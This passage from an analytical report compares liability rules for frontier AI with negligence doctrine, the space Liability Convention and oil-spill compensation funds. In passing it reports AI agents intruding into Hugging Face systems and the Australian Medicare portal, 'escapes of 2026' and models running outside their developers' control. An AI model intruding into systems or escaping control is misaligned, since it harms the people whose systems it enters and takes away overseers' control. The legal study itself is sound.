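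Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can cover the decision to go ahead with an activity, but the cases he cites show that such negligence is hard to prove. The cricket club won in *Bolton* because the chance of hitting anyone was so small, and *Lance* concerned a drug allegedly too harmful for anyone to use. Few juries would say that about a frontier model. If the benefits of release outweigh the risks, the developer was not negligent even on Ramakrishnan's reading, and the victim gets no compensation. Weil overstates the doctrine's limits, but he is right that it leaves some victims uncompensated.

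Weil argues that strict liability would also make causation easier to prove. Under negligence, a claimant who shows that a developer carelessly skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to prevent it, which is hard when nobody can trace the fault through the model. Under strict liability, the claimant need only connect the model to the injury. Ramakrishnan answers that judges already relax the causation requirement when negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after receiving twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court allowed the inference that the overdose was to blame, because the rule against overdoses exists to prevent that sort of harm. Ramakrishnan thinks that judges who lost this flexibility under strict liability might dismiss more cases for lack of causation,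 though he calls this speculative.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, bases her case for no-fault liability on AI's unpredictability. AI's creators do not fully understand what their systems do or why, so it is hard to say what a careful developer should have foreseen. She compares this to the early days of nuclear power. Her example is a widely used health-care algorithm that favoured white patients over Black patients in choosing who needed extra care. She concludes that the algorithm arguably passes the six-factor test. She limits her claim to some uses of AI and to injuries to people, land or personal property.

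The category of abnormally dangerous activities would have to stretch far to cover Henson's example, a biased ranking of patients. Such a ranking can do serious harm, but better auditing might well have corrected it, which counts against strict liability under the third factor. Henson would also drop common usage and place from the test, tacitly admitting that they fit AI badly. AI's unpredictability does not obviously support strict liability under the Restatement (Third), which requires a foreseeable risk. A developer may be able to foresee that a model will cause some serious accident without knowing what kind, and courts would need to accept such general foresight as sufficient.

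*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) makes the most direct use of the doctrine since the Hugging Face intrusion. Porcaro would make the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using a model, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from either. OpenAI was both in the July intrusion. In other cases the rule has odd results: a cloud company could be liable for a model it runs for a customer, while a developer that published the weights but neither hosted nor used the model would apparently owe nothing. Weil would instead place liability on the developer.

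Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the category for physical harm. He thinks the doctrine could stretch to cyberattacks, particularly those with physical effects, and that state legislatures could adopt it if judges would not. Ramakrishnan's own proposal might help more with stolen data. He would have courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not commit what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, which would get around the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness, but not that its servers suffered physical damage.

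### Is the danger obvious enough?

Some people who share Weil's worries about advanced AI think strict liability is the wrong reform to pursue. They argue that courts applied it to blasting and wild animals after people had seen the damage and when experts and the public agreed about the danger, whereas catastrophic AI risk has not materialised and experts disagree about it. They add that a blaster imposes risk mostly for its own profit, while advanced AI could benefit everyone, and that it is unfair to hold a developer liable for AI behaviour that nobody yet knows how to rule out. Even if strict liability became law, they expect judges to reintroduce fault, as happened with product defects. They would keep fault as the test but require the developer to prove it was not at fault.

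These critics also wrote that "even Gabriel Weil accepts" that advanced AI is very unlikely to meet the legal definition. Weil objected that this was not his view. He had written that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", but also that the evidence supports finding a highly significant risk even when developers take reasonable care. He thinks a court persuaded by the arguments about extinction should extend the category to advanced AI, because the reasons for the category apply. Weil and his critics are therefore not far apart on what courts would do today, but they disagree about how much proof of danger a court should demand before it changes the law.

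The fairness argument is weak, because the inability to guarantee how a model will behave is close to what the third factor requires, and a similar inability was no defence for the contractors in Brooklyn. The argument about consensus is stronger. Loss of control has been documented since the escapes of 2026, but courts usually want to see an activity's characteristic harm before calling it abnormally dangerous, which would be too late if that harm were a catastrophe.

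### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is practical and would stand even if a legislature removed every doctrinal obstacle. A general rule of strict liability would make a developer pay if its model taught programming so well that a novice learned enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, or made e-mail so efficient that a criminal could spread malware to more computers. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. The same would be true if a university bought a model, adapted it carelessly to diagnose rare diseases and harmed a patient. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that a developer cannot anticipate them all, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk.

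The second strand concerns benefits that developers do not capture. Weil answers the general version of this objection by proposing to subsidise AI, but Ramakrishnan points out that a subsidy for the company does not change its decisions about individual requests. Suppose a security engineer asks for a program that probes networks for weaknesses. The help is worth 20 to the engineer and to the people whose systems become safer, the expected harm from misuse is 2, and the developer earns 1. Under negligence, the developer can justify helping and keeps the 1. Under strict liability, it earns 1 but expects to pay 2 in damages, so it trains the model to refuse, and society loses a net benefit of 18. A general subsidy does not change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model helps. Only a payment tied to requests of this kind would work, and no government is likely to run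 such a scheme well.

Weil's best response is that customers can pay more. If the engineer's firm gets most of the 20, it should be willing to cover an expected cost of 2. The objection is therefore strongest where the people who benefit pay nothing, as with security research or published weights. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) likewise warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, and adds that it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

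A narrower rule would avoid many of these examples. Strict liability could apply only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not to harm from ordinary ones, such as writing e-mails. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. If they found the ability to attack a power grid unaided abnormally dangerous, they would still have to decide whether the same is true of finding flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. He says these capabilities differ in degree of risk, which negligence takes into account directly. He adds that once many models can mount cyberattacks, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers. His objection about drawing the line is stronger against courts than against legislatures, because statutes often set somewhat arbitrary thresholds, and a workable threshold need not track risk perfectly. Abraham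 and Sharkey (2026) take a middle position in *Untangling AI Liability*, in which negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes each govern different uses or harms.

Ramakrishnan concedes more to the other side on proof of breach. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks the family should not have to find an expert to show what the developer did wrong. Many of the independent experts used to work for the AI companies, and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. He would instead let the jury infer negligence from the malfunction, an approach that could also apply when a model violates a clear safety expectation. He considers a stronger version in which the developer must prove it was careful. Strict liability would also spare the family from having to find an expert, but he thinks such a malfunction is good enough evidence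 of carelessness that there is no need to abandon fault.

Negligence trials also produce information. To prove negligence, lawyers examine a company's testing, internal disputes and trade-offs, and what they find can damage its reputation and prompt regulators to act. Some scholars therefore prefer negligence to strict liability. Ramakrishnan grants that the argument has force but doesn't think it justifies denying claimants his malfunction rule, since it seems wrong to make a person with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also thinks claimants will look for evidence of wrongdoing under either rule, because it can bring punitive damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleged, for example, that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. The prospect of punitive damages therefore weakens the information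 argument against strict liability.

A less familiar objection is that strict liability could encourage riskier releases. If a criminal attacks someone using a model hosted by its developer, the logs may show which model it was. If the developer has published the weights, the victim may never find out. Under either liability rule, developers benefit from releasing models in a way that can't be traced, but under negligence, a developer that does so without good reason also risks being found at fault. Strict liability doesn't add that risk. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about decisions within a company. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can argue that better testing offers some protection against a ruinous judgment, but they lose that argument if the company must pay regardless.

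Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is preferable to strict liability, but that it should not be the main way to govern frontier AI. To offset the weaknesses he sees in any liability rule, he suggests extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, and possibly personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. He thinks even these measures would not be enough without regulation in advance and independent checks. In 2024 he had called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging.

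Such regulation might prevent more accidents than either liability rule, but it does not compensate anyone. If a developer passes every check and its model still injures a stranger, the stranger recovers damages under Ramakrishnan's scheme only if a jury accepts the malfunction itself as proof of carelessness.

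## Damage by space objects

If a satellite falls on a house in another country, the state that launched it owes compensation, even if the engineers took every care and even if a private company owned the satellite. About a hundred states have accepted this rule by joining the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention).

The rule depends on an earlier compromise about private companies. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to keep them out of space and the United States wanted to let them in. *Outer Space, Liability for Damage* (Pedrazzi, 2008) describes the compromise in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Companies may operate in space, but a state must authorise and continuously supervise them, and is responsible for what they do. On the prevailing reading, the state is responsible even if it supervised the company properly. The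 law of state responsibility does not normally make states responsible for the conduct of private firms.

### Who is liable, and for what

A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one accident can involve several launching states. If a Brazilian agency hires an American company to launch a satellite from New Zealand, all three countries are launching states. They are jointly and severally liable, and whichever pays the injured state can seek contributions from the others. Rocket parts and fragments also count as space objects.

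Article II makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and the label is accurate here. A launching state can reduce its liability only by proving that the claimant state, or someone it represents, contributed to the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. It loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. Nothing in the text excuses a launching state because of a solar storm or a saboteur from a third country, although the act of a stranger would have been a defence under *Rylands v Fletcher*.

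When one state's satellite damages another's in orbit, Article III requires the victim to prove fault. If a collision sends wreckage down on a third country, both launching states are liable to that country regardless of fault. They then divide the cost between themselves according to fault, or equally if fault cannot be established.

The treaty does not cap liability. Compensation must restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage, but "damage" covers only death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It also does not cover a launching state's own nationals, or foreigners who are helping to operate the object or who have accepted an invitation to watch the launch from nearby.

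Lawyers disagree about whether this is liability for lawful conduct. Stephan Hobe, in a contribution to Bratu, Makapela and colleagues' *Space Liability*, calls liability the consequence of an unlawful act. Pedrazzi thinks the treaty redistributes the cost of an activity that is dangerous but good for humanity, whether or not anyone acted wrongfully. The treaty's text supports Pedrazzi's view. It withdraws the one defence when the activity was unlawful, which would make little sense if every case involved an unlawful act.

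### How a claim proceeds

Only states can bring claims under the Liability Convention. A person who suffers damage must persuade a government to claim for them. This is normally the government of their own nationality, but if it does not claim, the state where the damage occurred or where the person permanently lives can. The government must present the claim through diplomatic channels within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. The victim may sue in the launching state's courts but does not have to do so before a government claims under the treaty. If they do sue, their government cannot then pursue the same damage under the treaty.

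If negotiations do not settle a claim within a year, either state can demand a Claims Commission. Each state appoints one member, and the two states jointly choose a chair. A state cannot block the process by refusing to appoint a member, because the chair then decides alone. The Commission should publish a reasoned award within a year, but the award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. Pedrazzi regards this procedure as the treaty's main flaw.

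### Cosmos 954

The only real test came early and involved Cosmos 954, a military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. The Soviet Union launched it in September 1977, and within weeks it was behaving abnormally. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador said later that day that the reactor was designed to burn up completely and that any pollution on the ground would be insignificant. He offered to send specialists, but Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the reactor, some of which arrived in March and May.

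Canada's armed forces and its nuclear regulator searched until October with American help, pausing for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. The sums below are in Canadian dollars and come from the statement of claim attached to the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981).

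| | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| Second phase, 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Canada claimed less than half the cost because it asked only for its extra spending, not for personnel and equipment it would have paid for anyway. It also left out interest and the American contribution, which Schwartz and Berlin (1982) put at about $3 million in *After the Fall*.

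Canada presented the claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the anniversary of the crash. It relied mainly on Article II of the Liability Convention, and also on the Outer Space Treaty. Under general international law, it argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by coming down in Canada, and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle binding on all states. Schwartz and Berlin thought the sovereignty argument extremely weak where debris does no material harm. They also thought the Soviet Union could rightly have answered that only the Convention applied, since its drafters had spent years working out the compromise and Canada was claiming the benefit of it.

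The difficult question was whether there had been any damage, since nobody was hurt and no building was hit. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. Another scholar, Peter Haanappel, replied that "damage" could not possibly include the cost of preventing harm that never happened. Schwartz and Berlin answered that contaminated land is already damaged, even if its lost value is hard to measure, and that a state should recover what it reasonably spends to avert an imminent danger. Their argument is better, because on Haanappel's reading a government that left lethal fragments on the ground until someone was hurt would have a stronger claim than one that sent out search teams.

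The two governments held three rounds of talks in 1980 and signed a protocol on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of what the search had cost Canada, to settle "all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. It had admitted that the debris found in the Northwest Territories came from its satellite, but it never admitted liability under the treaty, and the protocol does not mention liability. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space under which compensation includes well-documented search and clean-up costs. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi thinks they matter a great deal for how lawyers read the treaty.

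It is hard to know how much the law contributed to this result, since the Soviet Union might have paid something anyway for the sake of good relations. Without a fault requirement, Canada never had to show why the reactor had failed to burn up, an impossible task that would have meant obtaining the design records of a Soviet military programme. Hugging Face would have faced a similar problem in proving what OpenAI's staff knew. But Canada's costs, like Hugging Face's, were mostly for investigation and clean-up, and removing the fault requirement does not help a victim whose losses fall outside the definition of damage.

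### Why there has been no second claim

According to Pedrazzi, states had made only one claim under the treaty by 2008 and had never set up a Claims Commission. Orbital Radar's recent glossary entry *Liability Convention* still lists Cosmos 954 as the only claim, and none of the debris falls reported between 2024 and 2026 appears to have led to another.

Luck explains much of this. When the American space station Skylab came down over Australia in 1979, NASA's general counsel had already promised that the United States would pay anyone who could show that Skylab caused their damage, but nobody reported any. In October 2026 a car-sized fragment landed in an Indonesian oil palm plantation, close to homes, and The Straits Times' *Near miss* (2026) reported no injuries or property damage. Days earlier, an object 11 feet across had turned up in a Minnesota cornfield. *China Rocket Debris* (David,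 2026) links both objects to the Zhuque-2E, a rocket built by the private Chinese company LandSpace. If investigators confirm this, China is a launching state in both cases and would have to pay for any damage that comes to light, whether or not LandSpace was at fault.

Other victims have had losses that no government was willing to pursue. In February 2025 a tank from a SpaceX rocket damaged electrical equipment behind a warehouse in Poland, according to Universe Today. A ring weighing about 1,000 pounds fell on a Kenyan village at the end of 2024. The first reports mentioned no damage, but the Maxwell School's *O'Keefe Quoted in New York Times Article on Space Debris* refers to villagers with cracked homes and no clear path to compensation. When SpaceX debris landed on a Canadian farm, apparently without damaging anything, a writer for Scientific American asked contacts at the Canadian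 Space Agency how to hold the company accountable, and they told her to e-mail the company. A few thousand dollars of damage is rarely worth a diplomatic dispute, so in practice the treaty leaves people to bear small losses themselves.

The best-documented case falls outside the treaty, which excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals. In March 2024 a 1.6-pound metal post went through the roof of the Otero family's home in Naples, Florida, and through the floor below, while a son was in a nearby room. Brown (2026), in *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*, reports that the post came from a load of old batteries that the International Space Station had discarded and that NASA had expected to burn up entirely. If the post had landed in Mexico, the United States would have been absolutely liable for the damage.

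The family asked NASA for $80,000. Their lawyer explains in the IADC's *A Defense Attorneys Guide to the Galaxy* that she argued first for strict liability, reasoning that Americans should get what their government has promised to foreigners, and argued negligence as a fallback. The strict liability argument is attractive, but *Laird v Nelms* (1972) is a serious obstacle. In that case, which concerned damage from a military sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not let people sue the government on strict liability, however dangerous the activity. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

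### The insurance beneath the treaty

The treaty makes the state liable and leaves each state to decide how much of the cost to pass on to the company. American launch law took its present form in 1988 and has three layers.

The company must first carry insurance, or show that it has equivalent funds, for claims by outsiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, sets the amount at the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss to outsiders that the agency estimates has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The estimate is based on the rocket, its path and the people and property beneath. The law limits the requirement to $500 million, or less if the market does not offer that much cover at a reasonable price. The policy must also protect the federal government, so the insurance can help pay a claim that another country brings under the treaty.

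For damage above the insured amount, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to vote the money after the accident, and it is not available to a company guilty of wilful misconduct. The company is liable for anything beyond this. Suppose the FAA requires $100 million of cover and an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The insurer pays $100 million and the government may pay about $4 billion, which would leave the company owing $900 million that it may not have. Congress has always set an expiry date for this arrangement. The extension it passed in 2015 covered licence applications completed by 30 September 2025, so later ones depend on a further extension.

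The last element is a set of mutual waivers. The launch company, its customers, their contractors and the government each agree to bear their own losses and not to sue one another, even for negligence. If a satellite is destroyed on the pad, its owner therefore claims on its own insurance.

None of this makes the company liable without fault. An American whose barn burns down after a launch still has to sue under state tort law, and may have to persuade a court that launching rockets is abnormally dangerous. The arrangement also gives the company little financial reason to worry about a catastrophic accident, since taxpayers would probably bear most of the cost. The government therefore has to rely on licensing to limit that risk. The FAA will generally not license a launch if it expects more than one casualty among the public per 10,000 such launches.

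According to *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige 2026), Estonia's cabinet backed a much tougher bill in November. It would normally require €60 million of insurance per incident and let the state recover everything it pays to another country from the satellite's operator, even if the operator was not at fault. The company that chose the activity would then bear the cost, in line with Shavell's argument about activity levels, but only as far as it can pay. In *Space Liability*, Lulu Makapela worries that insurance requirements already deter newcomers, particularly from developing countries.

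### Bystanders and fellow participants

The law firm Taylor Wessing suggests in *From orbit to courtroom* that liability rules differ for damage on Earth and in space because accidents in orbit can be unavoidable. This doesn't explain the difference very well, because accidents on the ground can be unavoidable too, and the usual argument for strict liability is that somebody other than the victim should pay for such accidents.

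The legal theorist George Fletcher, writing about aircraft, gave a better explanation in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that people may recover damages for harm from risks greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return. A pilot endangers the homeowners below, who do nothing to endanger the pilot, so the pilot should pay for ground damage regardless of fault. But two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. Strict liability between them would exchange the risk of being hit for the risk of having to pay, so a victim should have to show that the other pilot flew less safely than normal.

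The treaty follows the same pattern. Pedrazzi describes absolute liability as the rule for "innocent victims". This is consistent with the treaty's exclusion of people who help with a launch and its inclusion of aircraft in flight, since an airliner poses no threat to satellites. The American waivers apply the idea more strictly by preventing participants from suing each other at all.

Risks in orbit are less equal than they used to be. A company with thousands of satellites endangers a country with one small satellite far more than the country endangers the company, so on Fletcher's principle the fault rule is now hard to defend between them. The rule is also hard to apply. Gabriele Redigonda, another contributor to *Space Liability*, points out that there are no agreed criteria for fault in orbit. Without them, a fault rule comes close to imposing no liability. Redigonda proposes building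 the criteria from the UN's voluntary guidelines on sustainable space activities.

### Objects that nobody controls

Nobody was steering Cosmos 954 by the time it reached Canada. Nor was anyone steering the SpaceX rocket stage that hit the Moon in August 2026, after it lost its ability to manoeuvre (Deng 2026, *Wayward SpaceX rocket slams into moon*). Losing control of an object doesn't excuse a state from liability for damage on Earth. The state is liable because it launched the object, and it can't end that liability by abandoning the object or waiting for it to break up.

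In orbit, a victim has to find some earlier mistake, such as a failure to move a satellite out of the way before it stopped working. Usually the victim cannot even tell whose debris caused the damage. There are more than 1.1 million pieces of debris at least a centimetre across, and surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026). Fragments drift and collide again, so better tracking now would not reveal where most of the existing ones came from. Absolute liability would not solve this, because the victim would still need to know whose debris it was. A compensation fund financed by a levy on every launch could pay for damage from unidentified debris, but the treaty has none.

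The same problem arises when copies of an AI model run outside its developer's control. A rule based on origin would still determine who owes compensation if investigators can tell which model caused the harm. Otherwise, only a fund could compensate the victims.

Some space lawyers think the treaty is already poorly suited to autonomous satellites. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, finds it unfair that a state might be liable for the decisions of a foreign company's AI merely because it provided the launch site, and wants to re-examine absolute liability. Wedenig (2025), in *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty*, concludes that highly advanced AI could be a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground on which states may suspend or leave a treaty. These worries seem overstated for damage on the ground. A launching state is already liable for objects that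 no one is steering, so having software steer them makes little difference. The difficulty is greater in orbit, where someone would have to decide what counts as fault by an AI pilot or the state behind it.

### Is an AI developer's home state like a launching state?

A treaty could make states liable without fault for damage that their AI developers' models do abroad. Under such a treaty, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States after OpenAI's agents got into the Australian Medicare portal, without investigating what OpenAI's managers knew. OpenAI's ability to pay would not have mattered. As the law firm E+H notes in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?*, making states answer for companies ensures there is always someone identifiable to hold accountable. The American government would also have had a financial reason to supervise its developers and make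 them insure. But Hugging Face, as an American company, would probably have got nothing if the treaty kept the exclusion for a launching state's own nationals.

Fletcher's principle supports the analogy, because most countries have no frontier AI developer and their people face the risk without imposing a similar one on others. The United States and China are more like two pilots in the same airspace, so a fault rule between them would be easier to justify.

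Publishing a model's weights is the act most like a launch. A known company does it on a known date, and afterwards nobody can recall the model. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can still monitor it and switch it off. The place of launch is also harder to identify for a model than for a space object. An American company might train a model at home and run it in a Norwegian data centre for a customer in Brazil. Copying the space treaty would make all three countries liable for the whole loss, although Norway may have known nothing about the model. Channelling claims to the state where the developer is based would be simpler.

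The analogy is weakest on misuse, because damage from falling debris is accidental, while much of the harm from AI will involve people who cause it deliberately. Under a rule as strict as Article II, the United States would owe unlimited compensation whenever a criminal anywhere used an American model to damage property in a third country. No government is likely to accept that. A treaty might be more successful if it covered only harm that no human intended, such as damage caused by a model that escaped during testing, and if its definition of damage included the cost of investigating and repairing computer systems.

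Governments also had less to lose in 1972. They did nearly all the launching themselves, so they were mostly accepting liability for their own rockets, and they expected to be victims as well as launchers. An AI treaty would require two or three countries to guarantee the conduct of private companies for everyone else's benefit. Those countries would probably want a liability cap in return, and would need more control over the companies than they have now. The United States can refuse a launch licence to a company whose rocket looks too dangerous, but federal law does not require a comparable licence to train or release an AI model.

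## Oil pollution from ships and offshore wells

The space treaty makes governments pay for accidents that private companies cause. For oil spills from tankers, governments decided that industry should pay instead: the shipowner first, whether or not anyone was careless, and then the companies that import oil. This scheme has had far more use than the space treaty. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) counts nearly 160 spills and about $1 billion in compensation. (The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, or IOPC Funds, are the intergovernmental bodies in London that pay out the importers' money.)

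### The Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, took a short cut near the Isles of Scilly and hit a reef. Oil came ashore in Cornwall, Guernsey and Brittany, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The captain had clearly made a mistake, so the main difficulty was getting anyone to pay, not proving fault. The ship flew the Liberian flag and belonged to an offshore company that leased it to an American oil firm. The owner asked an American court to cap its liability at $50, the value of the one lifeboat that survived. Britain obtained security for its claim by arresting a sister ship in Singapore, and in 1969 the British and French governments settled for £3 million.

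In other spills, the obstacle was proving fault. In 1950 a small tanker ran aground in a Lancashire estuary, and its captain dumped 400 tons of oil to save the ship and crew. The oil fouled the beach at Southport, but the town lost its case in the House of Lords because it had not proved negligence.

Governments responded with the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, which governs shipowners' liability, and the Fund Convention of 1971, which makes oil importers contribute to compensation. Revised versions from 1992 now apply in most coastal states, though not in the United States.

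### Three layers of money

The tanker's registered owner pays first, without proof of fault, up to a cap that rises with the size of the ship. The treaties state their limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on a basket of currencies and worth about $1.37 in 2026. The cap is SDR 4.51 million for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus SDR 631 for each further ton. For a tanker of 80,000 gross tons, which can carry about a million barrels, the cap is 4.51 million + 75,000 × 631, or SDR 51.8 million (about $71 million).

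The 1992 Fund pays victims who cannot recover in full from the shipowner, and a state can make further compensation available to its victims by joining the Supplementary Fund.

| Layer | Who pays | Most that victims of one spill can get, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner, through an insurer | SDR 4.51–89.77 million ($6–123 million), depending on the ship |
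| 1992 Fund | Oil importers in all member states | SDR 203 million ($279 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil importers in the states that have joined it | SDR 750 million ($1.03 billion) |

Compulsory insurance backs the first layer. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must be insured up to its cap, and member states must enforce this for all such ships using their ports, including those registered elsewhere. Victims can sue the insurer directly, and the insurer cannot refuse to pay because the owner has gone bankrupt. An offshore company with no assets is therefore much less of a problem than it was in 1967, if the insurance is genuine.

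The owner owes nothing if the damage resulted from war or an exceptional natural disaster, if a saboteur was entirely to blame, or if the whole cause was a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. The 1992 Fund still has to pay in most of these cases. It is exempt if it proves that the damage resulted from war or hostilities or that the oil came from a warship, and it can reduce payments to people who contributed to their own losses. Victims must prove that the oil came from a ship, but they need not show which one. The fund can therefore compensate them when the ship is unidentified, whereas the space treaty provides no compensation when nobody can tell whose debris did the damage.

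An owner loses the cap only if the damage resulted from its own act or omission, "committed with the intent to cause such damage, or recklessly" and knowing that damage would probably result. Ordinary negligence is not enough, and neither is the crew's recklessness. The insurer keeps the cap even if the owner loses it.

The Convention also channels claims to the owner. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the salvors, or the company that chartered or managed the ship, unless that person caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. The owner can still try to recover what it paid from whoever was to blame, so the channelling is looser than in nuclear law.

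### The levy on oil importers

The drafters of the Fund Convention thought it unfair for shipping to bear the whole cost of pollution from a trade that also profits cargo owners. Any company in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year therefore has to contribute. The Fund keeps little money in reserve, so after a large spill it divides what it needs by the total amount of oil that importers received in the year before the accident, and charges them all the same rate per ton. Because the charge is based on that earlier year, a company cannot avoid it by importing less afterwards.

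The levy was used after the *Princess Empress*, a small tanker, sank in the Philippines in 2023. The Fund and the ship's insurer had approved assessments of 38,930 claims and paid 34,063 of them, according to IOPC Funds (2025). The Fund called for another £5 million from importers, who together receive well over a billion tons of oil a year, so this costs them less than half a penny a ton. The claimants, many of them in fishing, did not need a government to take up their case, unlike the Kenyan villagers whose homes the falling rocket ring may have cracked.

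However, the levy does little for safety, because an oil company that hires the best tankers pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest. Haykel sees the same weakness in flat levies on AI developers. Importers all benefit from fewer spills, but each pays only a small fraction of the cost of its own bad choices.

### Which losses count

IOPC Funds (2017) list five kinds of loss: clean-up and preventive measures, property damage, losses in fishing and fish farming, losses in tourism, and the cost of restoring the environment. The treaty covers reasonable spending to prevent pollution even if no oil escapes, as long as there was a grave and imminent threat. Canada had to argue for its search costs after Cosmos 954, but a coastal state that sends tugs to a leaking tanker doesn't have to argue for its costs. The scheme also pays for purely financial losses, such as those of a hotel whose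 guests stay away from a polluted beach. Hugging Face might not recover such losses in an American tort suit.

For environmental harm, the definition covers only lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration measures that someone has taken or will take. If a spill kills 10,000 seabirds and nothing useful can be done to restore the population, no one owes compensation for the loss of the birds themselves.

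### The Prestige: when the money was not enough

The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old single-hulled tanker, began leaking heavy fuel oil off north-west Spain in November 2002. Spain refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke in two and sank. The oil reached Spain and France, and Portugal spent money keeping it away. Under the lower limits then in force, the owner's liability was capped at €22.8 million, and the 1992 Fund brought the total available to €171.5 million. The claims and awards below come from IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005) and IOPC Funds (2022).

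| | € million |
|---|---|
| Claimed by September 2005 (Spain 829, France 97, Portugal 4) | 930 |
| Awarded by the Spanish courts for pollution damage | 885 |
| Awarded for purely environmental and moral damage | 554 |
| Most that the owner's capped liability and the Fund could provide | 171.5 |

The awards took 16 years. In 2013 a Spanish criminal court acquitted the captain, the chief engineer and a civil servant of environmental crimes and awarded no compensation. The Supreme Court reversed much of this in 2016. It convicted the captain, held that the owner had lost its cap on liability, and made the insurer liable up to its policy's $1 billion limit. The courts then valued the state's own losses at €811 million, accepting the figure from Spain's public insurance body over the IOPC Funds' valuation, according to Consorseguros Digital's *Environmental liability the sinking of the vessel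 Prestige*.

The Fund's liability was capped and excluded purely environmental and moral damage. In 2019 it paid €27.2 million into court, nearly all that remained of its share, and IOPC Funds (2019) set each claimant's payment at 15.22% of the award. The Spanish government had already compensated many fishermen and businesses, so taxpayers bore most of the shortfall.

The billion dollars from the insurer has been harder to collect. The policy required the owner to pay victims before the insurer owed anything, and the owner never paid. In 2023 an English court refused to let Spain enforce its judgment because earlier English judgments had upheld that condition (Cyprus Shipping News, *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger*, 2023). The Convention makes direct claims against insurers easy to win by overriding such conditions, but only up to the owner's cap. Spain gave up that protection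 by seeking more.

Governments created the Supplementary Fund six months after the *Prestige* sank. Its limit of SDR 750 million, about €950 million at the exchange rate used for the accident, would have covered the pollution damage in full.

### The Erika: finding a richer defendant

The *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with a cargo of heavy fuel oil from the French oil company Total. There was again a risk that claims would exceed the money available. According to IOPC Funds records, the French government agreed to wait until other claimants had been paid in full, and Total agreed to be paid after the government.

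Some victims wanted Total to pay damages as well. Its staff had inspected and approved the ship, which was almost 25 years old. In 2008 a Paris court convicted the company of causing pollution through carelessness. An appeal court upheld the conviction but decided that Total was in effect the charterer, so channelling protected it from damages claims. In 2012 France's highest court held that the exception applied, because Total had been reckless and must have known that damage would probably result. The court also approved compensation for harm to nature itself, which the Convention excludes.

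This reading of the treaty is debatable. Approving an old ship with valid safety certificates looks more like negligence than like acting in the knowledge that a disaster is likely. If poor vetting is enough to make charterers liable, channelling gives them little protection. However, the ruling gave oil companies a reason to hire better ships, which the flat levy does not. The European Court of Justice found another way round channelling in 2008, when it held that spilled oil is waste. A company that helped cause the spill might therefore have to pay under European waste law for clean-up costs that the Fund did not cover.

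### The American alternative

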